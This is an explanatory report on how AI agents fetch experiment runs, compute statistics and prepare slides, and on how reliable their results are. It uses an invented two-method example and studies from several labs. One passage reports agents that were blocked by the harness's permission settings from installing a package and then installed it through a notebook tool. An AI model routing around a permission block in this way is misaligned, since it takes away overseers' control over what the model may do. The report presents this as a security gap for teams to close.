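# Reliability and verification of AI agents that produce research analyses, figures and presentations

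## What these agents do and how researchers use them

An AI agent for research analysis is a language model that fetches experiment results, computes statistics from them, draws figures and prepares a report or slides. It works by calling tools, such as a database query or a Python session, and reading what they return. Machine-learning research suits these agents well because its experiments run on computers and store their results in files and databases that an agent can open. A researcher can ask for finished slides in one sentence instead of spending an afternoon collecting numbers and arranging plots.

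Such an agent is reliable to the extent that the numbers, figures and conclusions in the finished document agree with what the experiments measured. Verification means checking that agreement, and can range from tracing one number back to the file that contains it to repeating the whole analysis.

### Runs, seeds and experiment trackers

A run is one execution of an experiment. For example, when a researcher trains an image classifier, the training program starts with settings such as the model size, dataset and learning rate. It then runs for minutes or weeks, recording measurements along the way. The run's final status shows whether it finished, someone stopped it, or it crashed. A crashed run still has the measurements recorded before it failed.

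In every training run, the program picks the model's initial parameters at random and shuffles the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs with the same settings and seed should give nearly the same result, but runs with different seeds will usually differ a little. Researchers therefore repeat an experiment with several seeds and use the spread of the results to judge whether a gap between two methods is due to more than chance.

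A project soon accumulates hundreds of runs, many of them false starts. Experiment trackers, such as Weights & Biases and MLflow, store the runs so that people can search and compare them. The training program sends the tracker each run's settings, measurements and status. People view this data on a web page, and scripts or agents request it through a programming interface.

The experiment's code often also writes result files, such as logs, CSV tables or JSON files. These files record measurements, whereas a summary that an agent writes later is a statement about those measurements and may be wrong.

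### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or query a tracker. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies these abilities by giving the model a list of tools and a description of each. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured text with the tool's name and inputs, such as a query for all runs of method B. The harness executes the call and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer, and a long request can take hundreds of these rounds. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google all work this way.

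This arrangement affects the numbers in a report because a model has no information about a run beyond what its instructions and tool calls provide. If a query leaves out the status column, the model gets no indication that a run crashed.

A number in the final output may come from a plotting script that reads it straight from a table, or the model may write the digits itself from something it read many rounds earlier. A script always copies the value it points to exactly, whereas a model usually copies correctly but isn't guaranteed to by its design.

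### An invented project

In this invented example, a team compares two methods, A and B, for training an image classifier. It starts five runs of each method, with five different seeds, and records test accuracy, the percentage of images kept out of training that the finished model labels correctly. All five runs of method A finish. Two runs of method B crash, and the tracker still shows the last accuracy logged for the two crashed runs.

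| Seed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| 2 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 71.9 |
| 4 | 71.5 | 64.0 (crashed, last logged value) |
| 5 | 71.6 | 66.0 (crashed, last logged value) |

A researcher on the team now tells an agent to compare methods A and B and make three slides. The request doesn't specify which runs to include, which statistic to use or how to handle the crashes. The agent has to make these choices, whether or not it reports them.

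### From the request to the slides

**Retrieve.** The agent queries the tracker for the project's runs, filters them by method and requests the fields it expects to need. It passes on a table in which each row lists a run's identifier, method, seed and accuracy, plus its status if the agent requested it. Here the table should have ten rows.

**Compute.** The agent writes a short script that reads the table and calculates the mean and a measure of spread for each method. Method A has a mean of 71.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. Method B's results depend on which rows the script includes. The mean is 71.8 for the three finished runs, 0.4 points above A, but 69.1 for all five rows, 2.3 points below A. This step produces a summary table with the means and spreads and, if the script kept them, the number of runs behind each.

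**Draw.** The agent writes plotting code, perhaps for a bar chart with error bars, and saves the chart as an image. If the harness can return images, the model can look at the chart and correct it. The image file that goes on to the next step shows the means as the heights of two bars and no longer includes the run identifiers.

In the writing step, the model produces a headline, a description of the set-up, a conclusion and possibly a caveat. It writes sentences such as "Method B improves accuracy by 0.4 points," often typing the digits itself as well as choosing the verb. "Improves" is a strong word for this project, since chance could easily produce a gap of 0.4 points between three runs and five runs with these spreads.

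The agent lays out the text and the image on three slides, usually by writing code that generates a presentation file, and gives the deck to the researcher. Slides have little space, so the agent could easily cut a note about two crashed runs.

Agents do not always follow this order. One may return to the tracker after a chart looks odd, or rewrite the conclusion after laying out the slides. But the material still shrinks from ten rows to two means, then to two bars, then to one sentence. Someone who sees only the sentence cannot tell that two runs crashed, or which of the two possible averages the agent used. To check the slide, that person has to retrace these steps, which is possible only as far as the agent kept the table, the script and the identifiers.

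### How research groups use agents

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provides a common vocabulary for this kind of work. It divides research and development at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 jobs in the American economy, which economists use to estimate how far AI may affect each one. Its closest entry to an AI researcher was too coarse for Epoch AI's purpose. The first task in that entry, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's list splits a task wherever AI might plausibly automate the parts at very different times.

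OpenAI, which has since adopted the classification, describes the six phases as follows:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the serving of models
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and work from outside
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

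The request for three slides falls under "Analyze" and "Communicate". Retrieving and computing are analysis, writing and layout are communication, and a figure can be either.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 2, AI assists while a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, AI leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. For example, someone might ask for three slides and review the deck at the end. Level 5 means little or no human involvement.

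The ratings are the authors' estimates, which they call quite subjective. Epoch AI notes that the newsletter presents its writers' views, not necessarily the organisation's. The authors could draw on earlier work at Epoch AI, in which Owen interviewed AI researchers to describe their work tasks in detail.

The fullest account of agents inside one laboratory is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on September 6, 2026. The company sorted the tokens (word fragments) that its coding agents processed into Epoch AI's categories. Use rose in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure already dominated in January and grew further. Technical help and the monitoring of runs also rose notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

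By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the staff's working time.

The 3.1 figure measures running time. One person may have four or more agents working at once, so the ratio does not mean each researcher gains the output of three colleagues. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

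The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also rose, and in August 2026 it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its available computing power grew over the same period. More experiments mean more runs to read and compare, which makes it more tempting to hand the analysis to an agent as well.

OpenAI's evidence on success is more limited. The company used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a human would need to do them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. However, in the last six months of the data, over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

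The classifier's results also cover only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, and OpenAI's charts leave out cases where the outcome was uncertain. These restrictions probably affect analysis more than coding, because researchers can soon tell whether a repaired program works, but an incorrect comparison of two methods may look as finished as a correct one.

These figures are all OpenAI's measurements of itself. In the same post, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that this claim rested on the company's own metrics. The usage figures also do not measure quality. An agent that draws a wrong chart and has to start again uses more tokens than one that draws it correctly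 the first time. OpenAI similarly says that the volume of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, because its relation to research progress is uncertain.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) separates engineering from research, and counts interpreting results as research. In March 2026, the company polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. On the most open-ended tasks in Claude Code, agents succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another Claude model judged whether each session succeeded, so the figure depends on how well that model recognises failures.

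In an experiment closer to analysis, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher investigating something, such as a poor benchmark score, went in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's proposal in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, the results show progress between models, but not that they choose better than researchers in general. Anthropic still lists choosing "which results to trust" among the things that people do better.

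Anthropic published a second set of figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which applied Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work. As Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude reached the "leads" level for 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and over 90 per cent was at "collaborates" or higher. No area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the measurements on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

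Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had a high degree of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

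These numbers support the claim that agents now do a large share of the work at two leading laboratories. They don't include error rates for analyses, figures or slides, so finding those rates requires looking at how agents perform on the individual steps.

### Agents that build software and agents that run experiments

Most of the agents in these laboratories are coding agents, and analysis differs from ordinary programming in ways that affect how well they do it. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of how neural networks function internally), draws this distinction in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), which covers several months of work with that year's models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

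Goodfire separates developer agents, which build or repair lasting software, from experimenter agents, which complete experiments to find something out. The software should be efficient, robust and easy to maintain, while the experiment's conclusions should be valid, succinct and informative. The agent that makes three slides about methods A and B is an experimenter agent, even if it spends nearly all its time writing code.

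Goodfire judged that most agents in 2025 were better suited to software development than to experiments. Public code repositories and programming forums offered far more training material on good software than existed on good experiments. More customers wanted software, and companies' benchmarks mostly tested it. Demand and benchmarks have since shifted, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's interest in research tasks shows, so the last two reasons fit 2025 better than late 2026.

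In an early test of its experimenter agent, Scribe, Goodfire gave the agent example code for loading the DNA model Evo 2, a tool that separates the model's internal activity into individual features, and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. Goodfire asked it to find interesting features related to known biology. Scribe returned a figure with several candidates, including one that responded to DNA that encodes ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported that feature in the Evo 2 paper, so the company could confirm the finding against earlier work, which isn't possible for a new result.

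Goodfire's biggest practical lesson was to give the agent a Jupyter notebook. A notebook is a document made of cells, each containing a piece of code with its output directly beneath. A Python process keeps everything in memory from one cell to the next. Most agents at the time wrote a script and ran it from the beginning. If the script spent several minutes loading a large model and then failed on a trivial error, the agent had to correct the file and load the model again. In a notebook, the model stays loaded and the agent corrects and reruns only the cell that failed.

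Some products already let agents edit notebook files, but a person then had to run the code and report the output. Goodfire built a tool that lets the agent run the cells itself. The tool uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software, and returns text, error messages and images to the agent. An agent with such a tool can inspect its own plots before passing them on.

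Notebooks also left a better record than scripts. Agents that worked with scripts tended to create new files instead of editing old ones, so projects filled up with scattered image files and near-duplicate scripts called run_analysis.py, run_analysis_new.py and run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py. It was then hard to tell which script had drawn a chart. A notebook keeps the code, results and comments in one file, and Goodfire had its agent name each file with a timestamp and a description. In the invented project, a colleague could open the notebook and see the value 71.8 under the line of code that selected three runs.

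The memory that makes notebooks fast also makes this record less reliable. An agent can run cells in any order and edit a cell after running it, so the code on the page may no longer be the code that produced the number below it.

The notebook tool also opened a security gap. Goodfire saw agents try to install a software package from the command line, get blocked by the harness's permission settings, and then install it through the notebook. Teams that give agents this tool need a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) or their own security checks.

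Even in a better workspace, an agent can lack context. A programmer adding a feature can often learn what they need from the current code, but Goodfire observes that much of the relevant knowledge in a research project is in chat threads, memories of abandoned ideas and conversations between colleagues. For example, the two runs of method B may have crashed because a disk filled up, in which case the crashes have no bearing on the method and the team can repeat the runs, or because the method made training unstable, which is a finding that belongs on the slides. The only record of the cause may be a message that the agent never receives.

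### Why a finished analysis has no pass-or-fail test

Programmers write unit tests, small programs that run a piece of software on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one. A developer agent can run these tests after every change and keep working until they all pass. Software that passes may still have faults that nobody thought to test for, but the tests give the agent a clear signal during the work and give the person something to check afterwards. Research has no such "verifiable reward", as Goodfire puts it, so the agent has to judge for itself when an experiment is complete and whether the result is correct.

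The invented project shows a limit of unit tests. Suppose one script averages the three finished runs of method B and another averages all five rows. Both run without an error message. A unit test can confirm that the averaging function returns 71.8 for the values 72.4, 71.1 and 71.9, and both scripts will pass it because both use the function correctly. But they reach opposite conclusions because they average different rows. A program can't check which choice is right until a person has decided which runs belong in the comparison.

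Testing an agent's conclusion directly requires knowing the correct one in advance, and a researcher who knew it would not need the analysis. Benchmarks use tasks with known answers, which is reasonable for comparing agents, but the scores may not carry over to a live project. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raise the same doubt about the automation of AI research in general. They write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks and may not reflect what happens in real work.

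A script can check some parts of an analysis. It can count the rows, confirm that every accuracy lies between 0 and 100, and compare the number on a slide with the number in the summary table. These checks catch calculation and copying errors. Other questions require judgement, such as whether three runs are enough, whether the crashes count against method B, and whether "improves" is a fair word for a difference of 0.4 points. Goodfire found that its agents were biased towards optimism in such judgements. It had other agents criticise their work, but the main limit on the number of experiments was still the time people had to check them.

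## Retrieving the right runs from an experiment tracker

An agent's analysis starts with a query to the experiment tracker, and every later step depends on the rows it returns. If the query has a syntax error, the tracker returns an error message and the agent can try again, but a valid query that selects the wrong runs returns an ordinary-looking table, which the agent may go on to average, plot and describe.

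### How an agent reaches a tracker

An agent can retrieve runs by writing Python code that uses the tracker's own library, or by using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind Goodfire's notebook tool. With MCP, the tracker's maker supplies a server, a program that lists its tools with each one's name, description and accepted inputs. The harness passes this list to the model and forwards the model's tool calls to the server, which queries the tracker with the researcher's access key.

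Weights & Biases' *Use the W&B MCP Server* lists tools for most steps of such a request. In an unfamiliar project, the agent can list the teams and projects its API key can access, then check which metrics and settings the project's runs contain. The main query tool, query_wandb_tool, fetches runs with their settings and summary values. It uses GraphQL, a query language that returns only the fields named in the query, so the agent sees a run's status only if the query includes that field. Other tools fetch a metric's values over time, compare two runs, or check one run for overfitting and invalid numbers.

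The server also covers traces, which are step-by-step records of what a language-model application received and produced. One tool counts traces or errors without returning their contents. Another retrieves the traces but shortens inputs and outputs by default. An agent asked to judge a chatbot's answers may therefore judge only the shortened versions unless it requests full detail.

The agent can save its work as a Weights & Biases report made of text and chart panels. If the report needs values that the agent computed, another tool stores them in the tracker as a new run. Because that run is stored in the same database as the experiments, a later query for accuracy could return the agent's calculations along with measured results. The team needs a tag or a separate project to keep them apart.

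MLflow offers a similar server, which it still marks as experimental. Most of the server's documented uses involve traces. A setting determines which tools the agent gets. According to a walkthrough by MLflow, the default selection has 26 tools for traces, automatic scoring, experiments and runs, while a selection for traditional machine learning has 32. Enabling everything gives 45. Fewer tools mean less text for the model to read. The default selection includes a tool that deletes traces, which an agent doesn't need for an analysis.

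### Queries that select the wrong runs

Queries to the Weights & Biases server must include the exact team and project names. If a name is wrong or the key lacks access, the result may be empty, and an agent could conclude that nobody ran the experiment. A wrong name is harder to notice when it matches another project. For example, the team may have an older project that tested methods A and B on a previous version of the dataset, with equally believable accuracies.

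Metric names cause similar mistakes because whoever writes the training code makes them up. One project might contain "accuracy", "val/accuracy" and "test/accuracy", where "val" stands for the validation images that researchers use to choose settings. The agent can find all three names by probing the project, but it has to read the training code or ask someone to learn which images plain "accuracy" refers to.

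Even with the right names, the agent may receive only some of the runs. Trackers send long lists in pages. According to Weights & Biases' *Runs*, the Python library requests 50 runs at a time, oldest first, and fetches more pages as a program works through the list. An agent that reads only the first page, or requests only the latest 20 runs to save space, misses any others. An older Weights & Biases guide warned that language models sometimes retrieve only the latest runs, and the current guide still advises users to have the agent confirm that it retrieved all of them. Neither guide gives a figure for how often this happens.

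Which runs go missing depends on the tracker. According to Databricks' *Search Runs*, the reference page for a hosted version of MLflow, a request returns 1,000 runs by default, newest first, with a token for requesting the next page. A list that is cut short therefore lacks the oldest runs in Databricks and the newest runs in Weights & Biases. If a team ran method A in March and method B in June, the missing runs would all come from one method.

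The Weights & Biases server also cuts off tool responses that exceed a token budget, 30,000 by default. If the settings and results of one run take 300 tokens, a response can hold about 100 runs. The agent can detect both kinds of cut-off by requesting the number of matching runs separately and comparing it with the number of rows it received.

A query can also return too many runs. Suppose a colleague had repeated seed 4 of method B after the crash. The tracker would hold six runs of method B for five seeds, and a plain average would count seed 4 twice. Weights & Biases' *Run*, the Python library's reference page for a single run, describes a run's identifier as unique, but not its name. An agent that selects runs by name may therefore pick up both attempts or keep the wrong one. Grouping the rows by method and seed before averaging reveals the duplicate, but the agent still needs a rule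 for which attempt to use.

### Final values, best values and sampled histories

A training run usually measures accuracy many times, but a table has room for only one number per run, which by default is the last one. Weights & Biases' *Log summary metrics* explains that a run's summary holds the final logged value unless the training code specifies another, such as the maximum, minimum or mean. According to Databricks' documentation, MLflow's request for a single run also returns the value with the latest timestamp.

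Suppose one run's test accuracy peaks at 72.9 per cent and ends at 72.4. A researcher who asks for "the accuracy" might mean either value, and the 0.5-point difference between them is larger than the 0.4-point difference between methods A and B. Researchers sometimes report the best value and sometimes the last, but a comparison needs the same rule for both methods. If the team changed its training code between the two sets of runs, the same column could hold maxima for one method and final values for the other.

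An agent can find a run's best value by reading its whole history, but the most convenient function in the Weights & Biases Python library, `history`, returns a sample of 500 points by default. For a run that logged 50,000 points, that is one in a hundred. The sample is enough to show the shape of a curve, but its highest point can be lower than the true maximum.

A user described this problem in the Weights & Biases forum post *Run.history() returns different values on almost each call*. Repeated calls gave different results, and the maximum differed from the one in the CSV file downloaded from the website. This is only one report, but it fits the documented sampling. The CSV file may also be incomplete. The company's *why are steps missing from a csv metric export* says that export limits can leave out steps, and recommends downloading the history as a Parquet file, a compact table format,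 to get every step.

The library also has a scan_history function that returns all records, but if the agent requests several metrics at once, it returns only the rows that contain all of them. Training programs often log the loss at every step and test accuracy once per pass through the data. A request for both would drop most of the loss values, and would return nothing if the program never logged the two together. Requesting each metric separately avoids this.

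The MCP server's history tool appears to sample as well, since Weights & Biases recommends it for curves over a GraphQL query, which "doesn't sample" and is therefore slower and uses more resources. An agent that needs an exact peak should use the full history instead. MLflow's equivalent request returns every logged value, up to 25,000 per page by default, according to Databricks' *List Metric History*.

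### The two crashed runs

A run's status is an imprecise basis for excluding bad data. Weights & Biases' *Run states* defines six states: pending, running, finished, failed, crashed and killed. A crashed run has stopped sending heartbeats, the regular signals that tell the tracker the program is alive. A failed run has ended with an error code. The same Python error can produce either label, depending on whether the training script closes the run properly when the error occurs. An agent that excludes only crashed runs would therefore keep the failed ones, even if they hit the same error.

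A run can also be labelled "finished" without completing its training. The tracker applies this label when the script calls the closing function, even if a mistake in the settings made the run stop after half the planned steps. Comparing the last logged step with the planned number would reveal this.

Weights & Biases' *Why is my run showing as crashed?* lists several causes: the program ran out of memory, hit an unhandled error, lost its place on a shared cluster, or received a command to stop. In rare cases, the network connection failed but training continued. If a run is visibly still training on its own machine, the usual cause is a connection problem, according to Weights & Biases' *Why is a run marked crashed in W&B when it's training fine*.

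In the invented project, method B's mean is 71.80 per cent if the team drops the two crashed runs and 69.08 per cent if it counts their last values, compared with 71.40 per cent for method A. The team can't tell which filter is right until it knows why the runs crashed.

| Cause of the crashes | What it means for the comparison | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| The connection failed but training continued | The tracker lacks results that exist on the training machine | Upload the missing data and use all five runs |
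| The cluster stopped the jobs, or a disk filled up | The crashes have nothing to do with method B | Repeat seeds 4 and 5 |
| The program ran out of memory | Method B may need more memory than method A | Compare memory use, then repeat the runs on a larger machine |
| Method B made training unstable | The crashes are a result of the method | Report that two of five runs failed, beside the mean of the other three |

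If a full disk caused the crashes, including 64.0 and 66.0 would penalise method B for a hardware fault and compare partly trained models with fully trained ones. If the method itself was unstable, dropping the two runs would hide its main weakness, since 71.80 is method B's average only when training succeeds. The average of 69.08 would still be a poor summary in that case, because it depends on when each run crashed, and an earlier crash would probably have left a lower value.

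The missing runs could easily change the result. Method B would match method A's mean over five seeds if its seeds 4 and 5 averaged 70.8. All three of its finished runs scored above that, which is encouraging if the crashes were unrelated to the method but is weak evidence otherwise. The agent could also compare only seeds 1 to 3, which both methods completed. On those seeds, method A's mean is 71.30 and B's lead grows to 0.50 points. The team would need a statistical test to judge whether a gap of this size is more than chance.

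An agent can often look for the cause itself. Weights & Biases recommends reading the run's output log, which may contain a message such as "CUDA out of memory" (the graphics processor ran out of memory), and the scheduler's log if the job ran on a cluster. The run's history may also show the loss rising sharply or turning into an invalid number before the crash. If this doesn't settle the question, the agent should report both averages and the number of runs behind each, and let the researcher choose.

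### How agents perform on a company's database

The vendors' pages describe what their tools return, but not how well agents use them. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a similar task at a large online marketplace. The agent answered business questions by looking up tables in the company's data warehouse (a central database for analysis) and writing SQL queries. Like an agent searching an experiment tracker, it had to work out which stored data the question referred to.

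The test had 50 questions, ten from each of five business areas. Two versions of the agent, "Fast" and "Reasoning", differed only in the model configuration. Each answered every question three times, which made 300 attempts. The researchers started a separate session for each question and shuffled the order, so that one answer couldn't influence the next. They recorded every tool call, query and query result along with the final answer. With this record, they could see whether a wrong answer came from the wrong table, a faulty query or a misreading of the result.

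Before scoring any answers, the researchers checked whether the attempts were valid, because a failure such as a database login error does not measure the agent's ability to analyse data. The Fast version failed this check. It gave up early in 73 per cent of attempts and answered with real data in only 21 per cent. The Reasoning version never gave up early and answered with real data in 73 per cent, but it reached the limit on tool calls in 16 per cent. Under the researchers' rule, quality scores should not be trusted when the check fails, so the comparison between the two versions is weak evidence, and the Reasoning version's results are more informative.

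Experts wrote out the full expected method for the ten finance questions, including the required tables, filters and steps. In one case, the Reasoning version compared first-quarter revenue with the year before and came within about 0.3 per cent of the expected figures. But it did not use the official revenue table, and it left out the breakdown needed to explain why revenue had changed. In its 30 finance attempts, it failed to use the required table 15 times and skipped the expected breakdown 27 times. All 30 responses would have looked complete and plausible to a reviewer who read only the finished answers.

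Across three attempts at each of the 50 questions, the Reasoning version changed the tables it used or its interpretation of the query on 41. On another eight, it kept the same interpretation but returned different values, and only one question got stable answers. A different table does not always mean a wrong answer, as the revenue example shows, but someone who repeats a question later may get a different number with no indication that the source has changed. Kolli and colleagues regard the instability counts as lower bounds because more attempts could reveal more variation.

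The study involved one company, one agent and two unnamed models, and the company's own analysts supplied the expected answers. It tested warehouse queries, not tracker queries. Both require an agent to pick the right source, write a suitable filter and behave consistently when a request is repeated, so database studies like this one can test those skills. But they can't show whether an agent notices a crashed run, distinguishes a final value from a best one, or realises that a history is only a sample. A tracker may also be easier to query in some ways, because its runs share a standard structure, so the figure of 15 in 30 is not an estimate of how often agents choose the wrong runs.

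### Runs that never reached the record

Even a perfect query can return only what someone recorded. This is especially a concern when an agent both runs and analyses the experiments, because its own program may save only some attempts. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) compared a loop that saved only successful trials with one that had to record them all. Each trial consisted of a proposed change to a training program and a run to see whether it helped.

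The loop that saved only successes ran 50 trials and left no record of 43 of them. In a language-model training task, all 30 trials failed, so the record was empty, just as it would have been if nobody had run anything. In a task on bank marketing data, 13 of 20 trials failed, and the record contained only the other seven. Wong knew what was missing because a separate log counted all the trials.

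The figure of 43 is not a typical rate of loss. The loop was set up to leave out failures, so every failed trial was lost, and Wong chose the two tasks because their failure rates differed. The comparison does show how little a reader could learn from such a record, since someone who saw seven valid trials on the bank data would have no reason to suspect 13 failures.

Wong's solution is an append-only record, a file to which the software adds one entry per trial and never changes or removes an old one. The agent that proposes changes doesn't write to this file. A separate program, the control plane, manages each trial in a fixed order:

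1. It checks that the proposed change touches only the permitted files.
2. It creates a marker file to show that a trial is in progress, and the training run starts.
3. It reads the result and applies a fixed rule: keep the change if the metric improved, discard it if the metric didn't, or mark the trial as failed.
4. It adds the entry to the record and deletes the marker.

If the whole process crashes during training, the marker file remains. The control plane finds it at the next start and has to record a failed trial before it can begin another. Each trial's entry contains the proposal, the result, the decision, the type of failure if there was one, and references to the code change and the log. Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks with this system, and every one has a complete entry. The design requires complete entries, so this result confirms that the software worked as intended but doesn't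 measure how well agents behave.

An ordinary tracker gives weaker protection. It stores runs once they exist, so it has no entry for a proposal that failed before training began. Its entries can also change later. The Weights & Biases library lets a program edit a run's summary values or delete the run, and an MLflow search omits deleted runs by default. A team can get part of the benefit of Wong's system by listing its planned runs in advance. For the invented project, the list would contain two methods with five seeds each. An agent could then compare the query result with the list and report any missing seed.

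A complete record can still be wrong about what a run did. In a side experiment by Wong, the agent kept changing the batch size (the number of examples a model processes at once) in the training file. But in the mode the experiment used, the program ignored the file and took its batch size from elsewhere. The record listed each edit correctly, but an agent that used those edits to compare batch sizes would have been comparing runs with the same batch size.

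## What agents get right and wrong when they compute an analysis

Once an agent has fetched the right runs, it writes code to turn them into a result. That work can succeed on three levels: the code finishes without an error message, the answer matches a reference such as a published value or an expert's solution, and the data and calculation give good grounds for the report's claims. Code can finish and still produce a wrong number, and a report can make claims that its correct numbers don't support.

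### Is method B better than method A?

Suppose a hardware fault caused both crashes in the invented project, so the team can fairly compare method B's three completed runs with method A's five. The agent's script finishes without an error and correctly computes that B leads by 0.40 points (71.80 against 71.40).

Welch's t-test is a standard way to judge whether such a lead is due to more than chance. It compares two means without assuming that both groups have the same spread, and it takes four steps:

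1. Measure the spread of each method. The variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of runs. It is 0.125 for A and 0.43 for B. The square roots of these values are the standard deviations, 0.35 and 0.66 points.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference, which estimates how far a measured difference typically falls from the true one. Each variance is divided by its number of runs, and the standard error is the square root of the sum: √(0.125/5 + 0.43/3) ≈ 0.41 points.
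3. Divide the difference by its standard error to get t: 0.40/0.41 ≈ 0.97. The gap is about as large as the error that chance would typically produce.
4. Calculate the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information the runs give about the spread. Welch's formula gives (0.025 + 0.143)² / (0.025²/4 + 0.143²/2) ≈ 2.7. The value is low mainly because B has only three runs.

With few degrees of freedom, the estimated spread is uncertain, so t has to be larger before the gap counts as evidence. At 2.7 degrees of freedom, t must exceed about 3.4 to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. The p-value here is about 0.41, so two equally accurate methods would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 41 per cent of the time.

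The data therefore don't show that B is better or that the methods are equal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.0 to +1.8 points. A paired comparison on the three seeds that both methods completed gives no stronger evidence of a difference (t = 0.83, 2 degrees of freedom). If the true gap were 0.4 points and the spreads stayed the same, the team would need nearly 30 runs of each method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

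An agent can run Welch's test with one line of Python, but it also has to recognise that the comparison needs a test and write a headline that fits the result.

### What benchmark scores measure

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of agents that query and analyse data, describes grading only the final number against a reference as a limitation of current benchmarks. An agent can give a plausible answer based on the wrong evidence, and in a long task an early mistake may become visible only several steps later. The survey recommends grading the intermediate steps and the quality of the evidence as well as the outcome.

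*Fail Loudly* (2026) defines a "silent error" as a plausible but incorrect output with no sign of failure. Its audit found silent errors even in an agent that repeatedly verified its own work. The paper also tests RADAR, software that checks an agent's analysis while it runs and flags suspect choices. On three data-analysis benchmarks, RADAR raised scores and reduced silent errors and missing answers.

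Reference answers can also be wrong. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), experts re-reviewed 50 tasks from the bioinformatics benchmark BIXBench and revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of them. An agent that disagreed with the original answer on one of those 17 tasks may have been right.

Several recent studies follow the survey's advice and examine the steps agents took to reach an answer. Two of them, on neuroscience and clinical data, compare an agent's code with an expert's. A third, on industrial data, uses a record of the agent's calculations to trace its decisions.

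### Reusing neuroscience datasets

Neuroscientists often want to reanalyse recordings from other laboratories, but each laboratory stores its data differently. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave agents the data, code and paper from eight studies of brain activity in mice and asked them to convert each dataset to a common format. The converted data were then used to train a decoder, a simple model that predicts something about the animal, such as its position, from its neural activity.

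The researchers tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each agent converted every dataset three times, for 48 runs. In early trials, agents had guessed what data fields meant from their names and skipped basic checks, such as whether the number of trials (repetitions of the animal's task) matched the paper. The final instructions therefore required agents to do these checks and record them in a worksheet.

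All 48 runs produced a file in the prescribed format and trained the decoder. Agreement with the researchers' own solutions was less consistent, as the combined results for both agents show:

| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| Validation checks on the output | 210 of 234 (90%) |
| Dataset statistics, such as the numbers of trials and neurons | 161 of 228 (71%) |
| Decoder accuracy at the level of the reference solution | 110 of 186 (59%) |
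| Runs that passed every check | 11 of 48 (23%) |

These checks were sometimes wrong. In one run, Claude Code divided the recordings into time bins so coarse that they removed much of the change in brain activity, yet the decoder scored higher than the reference. For another dataset, Codex gave a variable in seconds where the reference used minutes. This counted as a mismatch, although the instructions didn't specify a unit and the choice didn't affect the decoder.

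Two people therefore rated 1,236 decisions, including how the agents loaded the data, constructed trials and handled missing values. The first considered 87 per cent acceptable, and the second agreed with the first on 90 per cent of the decisions. Each run involved about 26 decisions, so an average run had about three that the first person considered wrong or risky.

Most of the errors were in scientific choices, such as which trials, neurons or sessions to exclude, how finely to divide time, or how to derive a variable from raw signals, and few were coding failures. Unjustified filtering of trials and other data was one of the main error categories, and the totals for one dataset showed that agents had missed some of its data. A file with missing trials can still load and be used to train a decoder, but every later result will be based on a different set of trials than the researcher intended.

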